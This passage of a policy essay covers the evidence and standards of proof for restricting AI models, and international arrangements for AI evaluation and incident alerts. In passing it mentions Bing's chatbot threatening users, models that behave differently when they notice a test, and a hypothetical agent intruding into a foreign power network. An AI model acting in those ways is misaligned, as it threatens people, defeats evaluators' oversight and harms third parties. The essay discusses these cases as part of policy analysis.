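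These are fair examples of false alarms, but his description of the marginal risks as largely hypothetical is out of date. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review for policymakers, found that criminals and state-associated attackers were using general-purpose AI. Several developers had also added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

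Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. Suppose 15% of novices succeed at a dangerous task with a search engine, and each new model raises the rate by three percentage points over the previous one. After five releases the rate has doubled to 30%, although no single release added much. An uplift study would need about 2,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the first three-point increase.

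To decide whether to restrict one model, a regulator needs to compare it with what people could use instead, including models that anyone can download. Compared only with a search engine, a new model might look dangerous even if it added nothing to what those models can already do, and restricting it would prevent very little. The search engine stands in for a world without AI, so that comparison shows how much risk AI has added in total. A regulator needs it to decide whether AI in general requires new rules.

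### Who collects the evidence

The case for a lower standard begins with the need for somebody to produce the evidence. Casper and colleagues argue that a government that waits will mostly see what companies and researchers have reason to study and publish. In February 2023, for example, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what caused them.

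Fear of lawsuits can keep companies from recording dangers as well as from testing for them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* quotes legal advice warning companies that if engineers describe a design's dangers in emails, an opposing lawyer could use the emails in court. Some harms are also hard to measure. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult an ethnic group, but researchers still find subtler prejudice in the words the model associates with different people.

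Financial interests are another concern. The 2024 article that called for a high standard had 17 authors, and according to Casper and colleagues, five of them had business affiliations that the article didn't list. A longer statement that Bommasani and 19 co-authors published in 2025 does declare such interests. Casado told Fortune (2024) that as a venture capitalist "clearly I've got a bias". A financial interest doesn't make an argument wrong, but it matters more than usual here because the companies that would benefit from a high standard also hold much of the missing evidence.

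Sceptics of AI catastrophe see a bias in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting. So forecasts may overstate harm while companies report too little of it, and nobody can say which bias is larger. More independent testing would help with both biases.

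### Harms that cannot be undone

Waiting for evidence is reasonable if a government can correct its mistakes afterwards. It can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, or reverse the deaths in a pandemic. Casper and colleagues use the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine missions before it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986. Nine successes on their own are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

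Restrictions can also be hard to undo. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that emergency controls on AI would permanently expand government power, because each new technology would seem to require more controls. In their encryption example, however, a government gave up its controls, and encryption flourished afterwards. Delaying a medical model could also lead to the deaths of patients who would have benefited from it. Governments should demand less evidence when the harm is permanent and the restriction is temporary, and more when a temporary restriction is likely to stay.

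### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Demands for more evidence have delayed regulation before. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* presents three quotations and has readers guess which industry each concerns. A cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on smoking "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The third quotation, from Lofgren's letter about SB 1047, is hard to tell apart from the other two.

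The comparison with tobacco shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that they are abusing it now. Someone who doubted the warnings about GPT-2 could have used the same words and been right. The evidence on smoking was also stronger, since by 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that it causes lung cancer in men. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe.

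The analogy with tobacco and fossil fuels works better for hidden evidence. Fossil fuel companies misled the public about climate change although their own reports anticipated severe harm. An AI developer could likewise have a worrying test result that outsiders don't know about. The most direct remedy is to make developers disclose such results, which a government can do without first deciding whether their models are dangerous. The 2025 statement by Bommasani and his co-authors also mentions the tobacco and fossil fuel cases, so the advocates of evidence-based policy don't deny the history.

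### The evidence dilemma and the common ground

Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Policymakers may adopt useless or harmful rules if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. The review makes no policy recommendations. People on both sides of the dispute contributed to it. Bommasani, Kapoor and Casper helped to write it, and Narayanan advised on it.

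Policymakers can partly resolve the dilemma by collecting evidence faster. Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which restricts what companies may do, from *process* regulation, which makes them test, document and report. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, for example, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules now. Their 15 proposals include registering the most advanced models, having outsiders assess the risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

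The other side also wants much of this. Bommasani and his co-authors recommended in 2025 that governments encourage testing before release, require large companies to disclose more about safety, monitor harms afterwards and protect independent researchers from legal threats. Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency, auditing and legal protection for researchers as areas of agreement. In their earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute, they argue that reducing uncertainty should be a first-rate policy goal.

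They still disagree about how much to make compulsory. Casper and colleagues describe the cost of registering a model as practically negligible. That is plausible if registering means filling in a form, but not if it requires an uplift study with 400 volunteers. Critics also worry that reporting duties will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the reports persuaded policymakers that stricter rules were necessary.

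### Deriving a standard of proof from the costs of error

Better evidence rarely removes all doubt, so officials still need to know how probable serious harm must be before they restrict a model. They can derive a threshold from the losses that the two possible mistakes would cause. Let p be the probability that the model would cause serious harm if released, D the loss from restricting a harmless model, and H the loss from releasing a dangerous one. Suppose that correct decisions cause no loss and that a restriction fully prevents the harm.

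If officials restrict the model, they make a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p)D. If they allow the release, the expected cost is pH. Restriction is the better choice when

pH > (1 − p)D, which rearranges to p > D/(D + H).

Two governments could agree completely about the science and still make opposite decisions if they weigh the possible harm differently. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, H the loss from releasing a dangerous model, and D the loss from restricting a safe one. Officials should restrict the model when p is above D/(D + H). If D is 1, this threshold is 1% when H is 99 and 5% when H is 19. Suppose both governments agree that p is 2%. With H at 99, the expected loss is 1.98 from releasing the model and 0.98 from restricting it, so officials should restrict it. With H at 19, the expected loss from releasing it is only 0.38, while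 the loss from restricting it is still 0.98, so they should release it.

Legal theorists use the same reasoning for trials. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Legal Probabilism*, convicting an innocent person counts as nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so the threshold for conviction is a 90% probability of guilt. If the two errors are equally bad, as they might be in a civil case, the threshold is 50%. Doctors also treat some patients who are probably healthy, if the disease is deadly and the treatment is mild. Louis Kaplow's law article *Burden of Proof* uses medicine to argue for weighing consequences instead of relying on slogans about how many guilty people should go free.

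A low threshold has much the same effect as putting the burden of proof on the developer. If an inconclusive study leaves the risk estimate at 2% and the threshold is 1%, the developer must produce better evidence before it can release the model.

Kaur (2026) uses this logic in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* to calculate how large a test has to be. Suppose a regulator considers a wrongful release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and initially gives a model a 50% chance of being dangerous. If a dangerous model gives a harmful answer once in 100 tries and an acceptable model once in 200, the regulator needs 915 answers without a single harmful one. If both rates are 100 times lower, it needs 92,097. At the original rates, a regulator that initially gave the model a 2% chance of being dangerous would need only about 140.

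### When nobody knows the probability

The formula requires an estimate of p, and the critics of forecasting deny that anyone has a good one. Officials may not need a precise figure, however. If credible estimates run from 0.4% to 3% and the threshold is 5%, they can allow the release without settling the disagreement. If the threshold is 0.1%, they can restrict the model. The disagreement matters only if the threshold lies inside the range, as 1% does. (The tournament's medians also lie on either side of 1%, but they concern extinction from all AI by 2100, so officials couldn't use them for a single model.)

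Another approach does not rely on probabilities. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "anti-catastrophe principle", under which governments may act against the worst outcomes even without conclusive evidence. Sunstein also wants them to choose the cheapest effective means. It is hard to decide which worst cases deserve attention, because someone can imagine a catastrophe from almost any technology, or from going without it.

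The formula has the same weakness when H is very large. If releasing a dangerous model did a million times as much harm as restricting a harmless one, the threshold would be about one in a million, and no feasible test could show that a model's probability of being dangerous was below that. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward or punishment makes it rational to believe in God. A government can avoid this problem by requiring some evidence for a harm before including it in the formula. EU courts similarly don't accept purely hypothetical risks as grounds for precaution.

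Restricting a model because of statistics about other models may also be unfair. In a well-known legal puzzle, a bus hits a woman in a town where one company owns 80% of the buses. The company is probably responsible, with a chance well above 50%, but most people think she shouldn't win a lawsuit on that figure alone. A developer could raise the same objection if officials restricted its model only because 2% of large models had turned out dangerous. The objection is weaker against a precaution than against a verdict, since health officials quarantine travellers because of where they have been. But the developer should at least be able to present evidence about its own model, as the EU allows when it presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

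### Whose costs count

D and H are at least as disputed as p. California's SB 53 counts a harm as catastrophic if it causes more than $1 billion in damage, which is one possible figure for H. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which proposes common thresholds based on the expected harm from misuse, notes that New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. If H is $1 billion and restricting a harmless model would cost its developer $100 million in sales, the threshold is about 9%. If customers also lost benefits worth $400 million, D would be $500 million and the threshold would rise to 33%. If H were instead $100 billion and D were $100 million, the threshold would fall to 0.1%.

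The answer also depends on who does the calculation. A developer that bore the full $100 million cost of a restriction but expected to pay only a tenth of the $1 billion in damage would arrive at a threshold of 50%. Even if it reasoned well, it could take far more risk than the public would want. Governments therefore have good reason to examine the limits that developers set for themselves, including their risk tiers under the EU's Code of Practice.

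*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) treats the acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI as a public decision that engineers can't make on their own, and finds that no major jurisdiction has made it. Experts agreed on a standard of one in a billion for aviation, but there is no comparable consensus for AI. Publishing D and H would at least show people which values they were arguing about.

### Options between release and restriction

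Officials can also test a model further, or limit access to approved users, as the US did with Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June 2026. In an invented example where p is again 2%, a test costs 0.1, catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, and officials restrict any model it flags. Limiting access costs 0.2 and prevents 90% of the expected harm.

| Option | Expected cost if H = 99 | Expected cost if H = 19 |
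|---|---|---|
| Release | 1.98 | 0.38 |
| Restrict | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Test, then decide | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| Limit access to approved users | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The two governments that disagreed about whether to release or restrict the model would now both choose limited access. With only these three options, they would agree on limited access for any p between about 1.2% and 7.3%. Both would also prefer testing the model to releasing or restricting it immediately. This may be why people so often agree about gathering evidence even when they disagree about restrictions.

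A developer can't limit access to a model after publishing its weights, so for open models more of the decision has to come before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore recommends the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones.

Resilience also affects the calculation. If better DNA screening and faster vaccine production cut H from 99 to 49, the threshold for restricting a model would double from 1% to 2%. Investing in defences could therefore give developers more freedom without making the public less safe. But defences take time to build. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for keeping governments' options open, argues that governments need to start building expertise before the most powerful systems exist, because that also takes years.

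Governments can also agree on a response before they have the evidence. Bommasani and his co-authors recommend such "if-then" rules, which already exist in fields such as disaster policy. For the virology study, a rule might be that any model with a measured uplift above ten percentage points is available only to approved users until a study of 400 people finds a smaller uplift. People could accept this rule whether they thought such a result very unlikely or expected it within a year, because they would only have to agree on how to respond if it came.

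## What governments have already agreed about AI evaluation

To share an if-then rule, countries would have to agree on a test, a threshold and a response. In the virology example, these were an uplift study, a ten-percentage-point threshold and limited access. Governments have set up five international arrangements that deal with AI evaluation or with the evidence on AI risk. None sets a common threshold, and their provisions on tests and responses are mostly advice or general promises.

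| Arrangement | United States | China | What it asks of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network (since November 2024) | Member | Not a member | Share and develop test methods |
| International AI Safety Report (since 2023) | Backed the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one | Backs it | Nominate an adviser |
| UN scientific panel on AI (since August 2025) | Voted against appointing its members | Voted in favour | Consider its reports |
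| Paris Call (November 2026) | Not a signatory | Not a signatory | Outside testing "where appropriate"; alerts about serious incidents |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | Party | Party | Exchange views; set up a channel |

Only the US–China arrangement currently has both governments behind it, and it has the least published detail.

### Who belongs to the Network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Most members send a technical body without regulatory powers, such as AISI, but the EU sends its AI Office, which also enforces the AI Act.

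The members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the Network's name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The UK became the Network's coordinator at the same time.

Members describe the Network's purpose differently. The British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said its mission was to build trust. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the American testing centre takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Chinese membership seems unlikely as long as that is the American aim, whatever the other nine members would prefer. The China AI Safety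 and Development Association, which a group of Chinese institutions launched in February 2025, is a partial counterpart to the members' institutes.

China has the most detailed pass marks, but it has no representative in the Network. Members can still test Chinese open-weight models, since anyone can download them.

### Three joint tests

The members have tested models together three times. In November 2024, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They examined its academic knowledge, its abilities in several languages and how often it invented facts that weren't in a text it was given. The pilot was mainly meant to prepare for larger exercises.

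Singapore led the second exercise in early 2025. The institutes gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. A language model graded the answers, and people checked the grading. Both the strength of the models' safeguards and the reliability of the automated grader varied with the language and the type of harm.

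The grader's unreliability may be the more important finding for governments that want to compare results. Suppose a model answers safely 90% of the time in both English and Telugu. If the grader catches every unsafe answer but wrongly marks 2% of the safe English answers and 10% of the safe Telugu ones as unsafe, the model will score about 88% in English and 81% in Telugu. A regulator would see a seven-point safety gap caused entirely by grading errors.

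The third exercise, in mid-2025, tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cybersecurity. The participants used tasks from public benchmarks and said they were more interested in methodological problems than in how well the models did. Their reports on the second and third exercises list participants from every member except the US.

So the members can agree on a common test when they want to. But they chose the models and tasks separately each time, and no government promised to repeat the tests on new models or to act on a bad result.

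### Eight points of agreement and five open questions

In February 2026 the Network published its first list of agreed practices. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight. Evaluators should:

- define their objectives before they start
- be transparent enough for others to repeat the work
- match the way they run the model to the purpose of the test
- check the quality of both the design and the results
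- describe each evaluation separately in their reports
- make the main findings understandable to non-specialists
- take steps to make results robust and generalisable, including estimates of uncertainty
- consider different languages and cultures

Few statisticians would object to any of these points. In the second, the members use "reproducibility" to mean repeating an evaluation and getting the reported results, which is close to the European meaning and narrower than the one the US National Institutes of Health uses. NIST called the consensus "preliminary" and noted that it reflected much of the American centre's own work.

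The five open questions are closer to the disputes between governments. One is whether evaluations should use risk models, which are theories of how the thing being measured could lead to harm. For a test of virology knowledge, the risk model might be that a novice asks the chatbot for help, gets past a step that would have stopped them and produces a pathogen. Developers who sign the EU's Code must write scenarios of this kind. The Network hasn't agreed that evaluators in general should write them, and participants pointed out that some evaluations, such as public benchmarks, aren't meant to measure risk.

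The other questions are what to prioritise when money and time are short, what information to share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it.

AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises several of the answers that individual members have since published. The French institute recommends starting from the decision a test should inform and asking which results would change it. An evaluator can then run a quick test first and test in more depth only if the quick test finds something. Singapore's institute discusses how to build realistic tests for whole systems.

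Canada's institute addressed information sharing in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's innovation ministry, ISED. The paper recommends transparency by default and confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, one model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 87, but their confidence intervals overlap, so the second may be no better.

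That conclusion is correct for 100 questions, but officials who rely only on whether intervals overlap would sometimes miss real differences. With 1,000 questions, scores of 83% and 87% would still have slightly overlapping intervals, even though two equally good models would differ by that much in only about one in 80 comparisons.

The Canadian post also distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough information to understand a result, but no details that would help an attacker. Developers may need to know exactly how a tester got past their safeguards. Trusted bodies, including the Network's members, could receive sensitive findings such as jailbreak methods under secure conditions. If members adopted this, they would share evidence through the Network that outsiders, including China, wouldn't see. For now it is one member's proposal, and no member is required to share anything.

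### The guidance of July 2026

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The document is for third-party evaluators, who don't work for the developer. It covers automated evaluations, in which software grades the answers, and concentrates on existing tests of what models can do. It draws on both American and European texts, building on NIST's draft AI 800-2 and referring to the EU's validity rules.

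Suppose a hospital group hires a small firm to find out whether attackers could use a new model to break into its patient records. Under the guidance, the firm first writes down why it is testing, here to assess a risk of misuse. It then defines the *measurement construct*, the ability it wants to measure. It might choose "spotting security flaws in short pieces of code", since "hacking" would be too vague. If the construct has parts, such as noticing a flaw and explaining it, the firm should measure them separately.

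For construct validity, the firm has to justify why its tasks are relevant to the real world, explain its choice of tasks and scores, compare the benchmark with similar ones and discuss its limitations. The guidance warns that automation can distort the choice of tasks, because evaluators may come to favour those a machine can grade easily. A multiple-choice quiz on code is easy to grade, but someone looking for flaws in hospital software has no list of possible answers to choose from.

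The firm also has to check the benchmark itself. If all the best models score 98%, the benchmark can't distinguish between them. If the questions are public, the model's training data may include them. If another language model grades the answers, the firm should compare its grades with human ones on a representative sample, which would have exposed the Telugu problem.

The most specific advice concerns elicitation. The firm may try different prompts, but it should divide its questions into three separate sets:

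- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions, for getting to know the model
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions, for improving prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which the firm uses only for the final result

If the firm instead reported the best score from its tuning, the result would be too high. For example, if it tries ten equally good prompts and chance alone makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of four percentage points, the best score will on average be about six points above the true rate. Testing the chosen prompt on a fresh set of questions removes this bias.

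The separation makes the final result less precise. With 200 questions, the firm might keep 50 for the final result. A score of 75% on those 50 has a 95% interval from about 63% to 87%, twice as wide as the interval for all 200. The guidance calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that an evaluator with a very large set doesn't need to use most of it for tuning. The loss of precision will most affect small evaluators with small benchmarks, who are among the document's intended readers.

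For comparability, the Network's guidance is that grading should always be the same for every model, but prompts may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best. Elicitation should bring out ability at a level relevant to the test's purpose, which need not be the model's maximum. The EU's Code is stricter because it requires state-of-the-art elicitation, so a European developer could follow the Network's guidance carefully and still fall short of it.

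The guidance also covers models that behave differently when they notice a test. If a model mentions that it is being tested, evaluators should report this, but a model may notice a test without mentioning it. TC260's experts raised the same difficulty in Framework 3.0. The Network and China therefore share at least one technical problem, though they have no common forum for discussing it.

### What the guidance leaves out

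The hospital group may now know that the model spots 75% of the flaws in a set of code samples. It wanted to know whether attackers could use the model to get at patient records. The step from the score to that answer is interpretation, which the guidance excludes. The Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) repeats most of the exclusions in its short summary. The full list is:

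- how to build new evaluations
- how to interpret results
- tests of safeguards, including automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests
- tests of agents
- tests that need a specialist to judge whether a model performs at a professional level
- propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- uplift studies
- open-world evaluations, a newer type that gives models long, messy tasks in realistic settings

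These exclusions remove much of the evidence that governments disagree about. The guidance can't help a regulator interpret a study in which 12 novices succeed with a model and six succeed without it, because it excludes uplift studies. It also gives little help in assessing loss of control, because it excludes propensity tests. China's two refusal tests would be outside its scope even if China were a member.

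The members say they started with automated evaluations because these will probably be among the first that new evaluators run. They describe the other kinds of evaluation as important, say they may cover them later, and refer readers to existing advice, such as that from the research organisation RAND on uplift studies. They add that testing agents raises extra questions of method that other documents cover in more depth.

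This explanation is convincing for agents, which the members had already tested together in 2025 and named in Seoul as the focus of their next work. It is also plausible for uplift studies, because the field is young and NIST published its own draft on them only four months later. It is harder to judge for propensity tests. These tests are difficult, which would be reason enough to wait, but the members also attach different importance to them. The EU requires its signatories to assess loss of control, whereas the American centre's mandate doesn't mention it.

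The guidance gives no specific reason for leaving out interpretation. One innocent possibility is that a score means different things for different decisions, so there would be little general advice to give. A buyer may care about the average answer and a security official about the worst one. But interpreting results would also require members to say how much evidence is enough, and their laws differ on this. An American official and a European one could agree on how to compute a confidence interval but disagree on whether a model may be sold if its interval includes a dangerous value.

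Nothing in the document shows that a disagreement caused the omission. The Network's next publications should provide better evidence about the cause. If the Network covers agents, safeguards and uplift in turn and still leaves interpretation to each reader, the order in which it takes up topics will no longer explain the omission.

### The International AI Safety Report

Other arrangements address what the evidence means, at least in general terms. The International AI Safety Report began at the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England, where the governments present, including the US and China, supported a review of the science. The UK commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it and provides the secretariat. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

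More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, the EU and the UN, nominated members of an advisory panel. The US backed the previous edition but not this one. Advisers comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes into the text.

Governments approve the summaries of Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports line by line. This is slow and gives each government a chance to weaken a sentence, but it also makes the findings harder for them to disown later. The AI review is faster and gives its writers more freedom, but a government can back it without accepting anything in it.

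The interim version set out how the writers choose sources. A good source makes an original contribution, engages with earlier research, discusses objections fairly, explains its methods and their limitations, and has influenced other scientists. Peer review isn't required, presumably because AI research moves faster than journals. The influence criterion has a drawback in a field this young, because new studies haven't had time to influence anyone and influential ones can still be wrong.

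The writers say where experts disagree or studies are missing, but they don't use a fixed scale like the IPCC's, on which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. A minister who reads that a risk is "plausible" therefore can't tell whether the writers mean 5% or 50%. The review describes the evidence dilemma but leaves policymakers to resolve it, so it doesn't commit anyone to a test, a threshold or a response.

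### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The US and Paraguay voted against, although two of the experts are American.

The panel's main product is a yearly summary of research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The Assembly timed the first one for an intergovernmental meeting in Geneva in July 2026. The summary has to be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive" under the panel's mandate, so the panel can report what is known about a danger but can't tell governments at what level of risk to act. Military uses of AI are outside the panel's remit.

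The UN panel's work overlaps with the review Bengio leads, since both summarise much of the same research. The panel has the wider mandate because every UN member had a vote on it. That may matter to countries that will never test an advanced model themselves and have no seat in the Network. But American opposition weakens the panel's work on the models that raise the hardest questions, because many of the leading developers are in the US and the panel has no power to demand their test results.

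### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security comes closer to promises about conduct. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it on 9 November 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not.

The signatories promise outside testing of models "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company can avoid outside testing by deciding that it isn't appropriate, and nobody is responsible for challenging that decision. The promise of alerts is the closest the signatories come to an agreed response, but it covers only what to tell others after an incident, not what to do about the model.

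The Call has one advantage over agreements between governments. American companies could join it even though their government didn't, so some of the evidence could still reach other signatories.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry said that the two leaders had agreed on a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York. It was to cover AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Bessent kept export controls on chips out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

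The leaders reached an agreement during Xi Jinping's state visit to the US later that week. The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), covers it in three sentences in a list of eight outcomes. The two sides set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, planned the next exchange for November and agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

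*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts side by side. They are almost the same, but the American text has "SI" wherever the Chinese text has "AI". The White House said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government's own list doesn't use the term. Neither text defines the technology, though the difference in wording is probably harmless as long as both sides mean the same thing. Neither text repeats the limit to national security in Bessent's proposal.

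On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two governments to use the dialogue to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other to serious incidents (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). He made no commitment to slow AI development. China's public summary didn't mention testing before release (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). A week after the speech, the public still didn't know who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert.

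These gaps would matter if, for example, an AI agent being tested by an American company got into a Chinese power company's network without damaging anything. Under the American definition this would probably be a control incident, but the company wouldn't have to report it to the US government, which might then have nothing to pass on to China. If the company did report it, American officials would have to decide whether an intrusion without damage was serious enough to tell the Chinese government about. Meanwhile, Chinese engineers might have found the intrusion and concluded that it was an attack.

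In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns of this kind of misreading. He compares the channel with Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow and argues that China and the US lack shared criteria for when to send a warning and how to respond to one.

An alert would also need supporting evidence, because a government that had ordered the intrusion could send the same message as one whose company had lost control of an agent. To tell the difference, Chinese officials would want logs showing the agent's instructions, but American officials might be reluctant to hand over logs from an advanced model. Agreeing beforehand on a minimum set of records would help. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly suggests that the two sides begin with limited, non-sensitive technical information.

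Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) specifies that Trump objected to global rules. Xi proposed that the two countries coordinate on safety, which doesn't necessarily require global rules.

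The most concrete result of the meeting concerned weapons. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he gave a narrower version: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Software that chooses a target for a single drone without human involvement might comply with only the narrower version.

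Voice of America reported that the military agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it would work. The agreement is a shared principle about the use of AI, so a government could honour it without testing any models. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

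## Whether one country can accept another's safety evaluation

No international arrangement yet obliges a government to accept another government's AI test. Whether such an obligation could work depends on what the government would have to accept, which could range from a spreadsheet of results to a decision that a model is safe enough to sell.

### Four levels of agreement

Suppose an American laboratory runs an uplift study with 400 novices, half of whom may use a new model, and a European regulator is interested in the same model. The two sides could agree at four levels:

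- *Sharing data.* The laboratory sends its transcripts and each volunteer's result, and the regulator analyses them itself.
- *Sharing methods.* Both sides use the same task, control group and definition of success, but each runs its own study.
- *Accepting results.* The regulator treats the laboratory's figure, say an uplift of two percentage points, as if its own staff had measured it.
- *Accepting conclusions.* The regulator allows the model onto its market because American officials found it safe enough.

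A government can accept a conclusion without seeing any data, as countries do when they accept foreign driving licences.

*Mutual recognition* means that one country accepts another's test results, or conclusions based on them, such as certificates. A country can accept the results and still reach its own conclusions. Since 1981, for example, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have accepted each other's safety data on industrial chemicals if the laboratory followed agreed guidelines. Companies therefore don't have to repeat the same animal tests in every country, but each government still decides for itself whether to allow the chemical. The EU and the US likewise rely on each other's inspections of drug factories but approve drugs separately.

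For AI, the Network's joint tests and guidance have so far covered methods and some data sharing. None of the five governments commits in its main documents to accepting another government's results.

### From common science to common decisions

A natural argument for common tests is that governments with the same science will make the same decisions. It needs four premises:

1. The governments are measuring the same thing.
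2. They trust whoever ran the test.
3. They apply the same standard of proof.
4. They put the burden of proof on the same side.

If any of these is false, two governments can read the same report and decide differently. This can happen when they apply different standards of proof, as the threshold formula showed, or when they differ in how much they trust the tester. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous and passes a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. A regulator that trusts the tester lowers its estimate of the danger to about 0.5%. A regulator that sees a 50% chance that the tester would pass every model lowers its estimate only to about 1.3%. If both restrict models above 1%, only the regulator that trusts the tester allows the release.

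The table shows how the premises fare for five pairs of governments. The entries are judgements, especially those on trust.

| Pair | Same thing measured | Trust in the tester | Same standard of proof | Same burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK | Mostly | High; their institutes have tested models together | Neither has published one for releases | Yes; neither normally makes developers prove safety |
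| EU and US | Mostly for weapons and cyberattacks, less for loss of control | Fair, but some American tests are classified | No | No |
| EU and Japan | Partly | Fair | No; Japan has none yet | No, though Japan's planned law may bring them closer |
| EU and China | Little overlap | Low | No; developers' own risk tiers against fixed pass marks | Largely, before launch |
| US and China | Little overlap in published tests | Very low | No | No |

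The US and the UK come closest to meeting all four premises, but neither government routinely decides whether a model may be released, so they have few decisions in which one could use the other's evaluation. The EU and China both expect developers to meet certain requirements before launch, but they test for different things. The EU and the US want similar tests for misuse but disagree about who bears the burden of proof when the results are unclear.

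Better common tests would help with measurement and, if both countries took part, with trust. They wouldn't change the standard or the burden of proof, which governments set by law and policy. Differences in these rules matter less when the evidence is overwhelming. If 90% of novices succeeded at a dangerous task with a model and 15% without it, officials in all five places would presumably be alarmed, whatever their rules on doubtful cases.

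### The beef hormone dispute

Governments have tried to settle disputes about food safety with science. Under the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement)* (1994), members must base food safety measures on a risk assessment and may not maintain them without sufficient scientific evidence. They may still choose more protection than international standards provide. The EU and the US both accepted these rules but still spent years disputing the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef.

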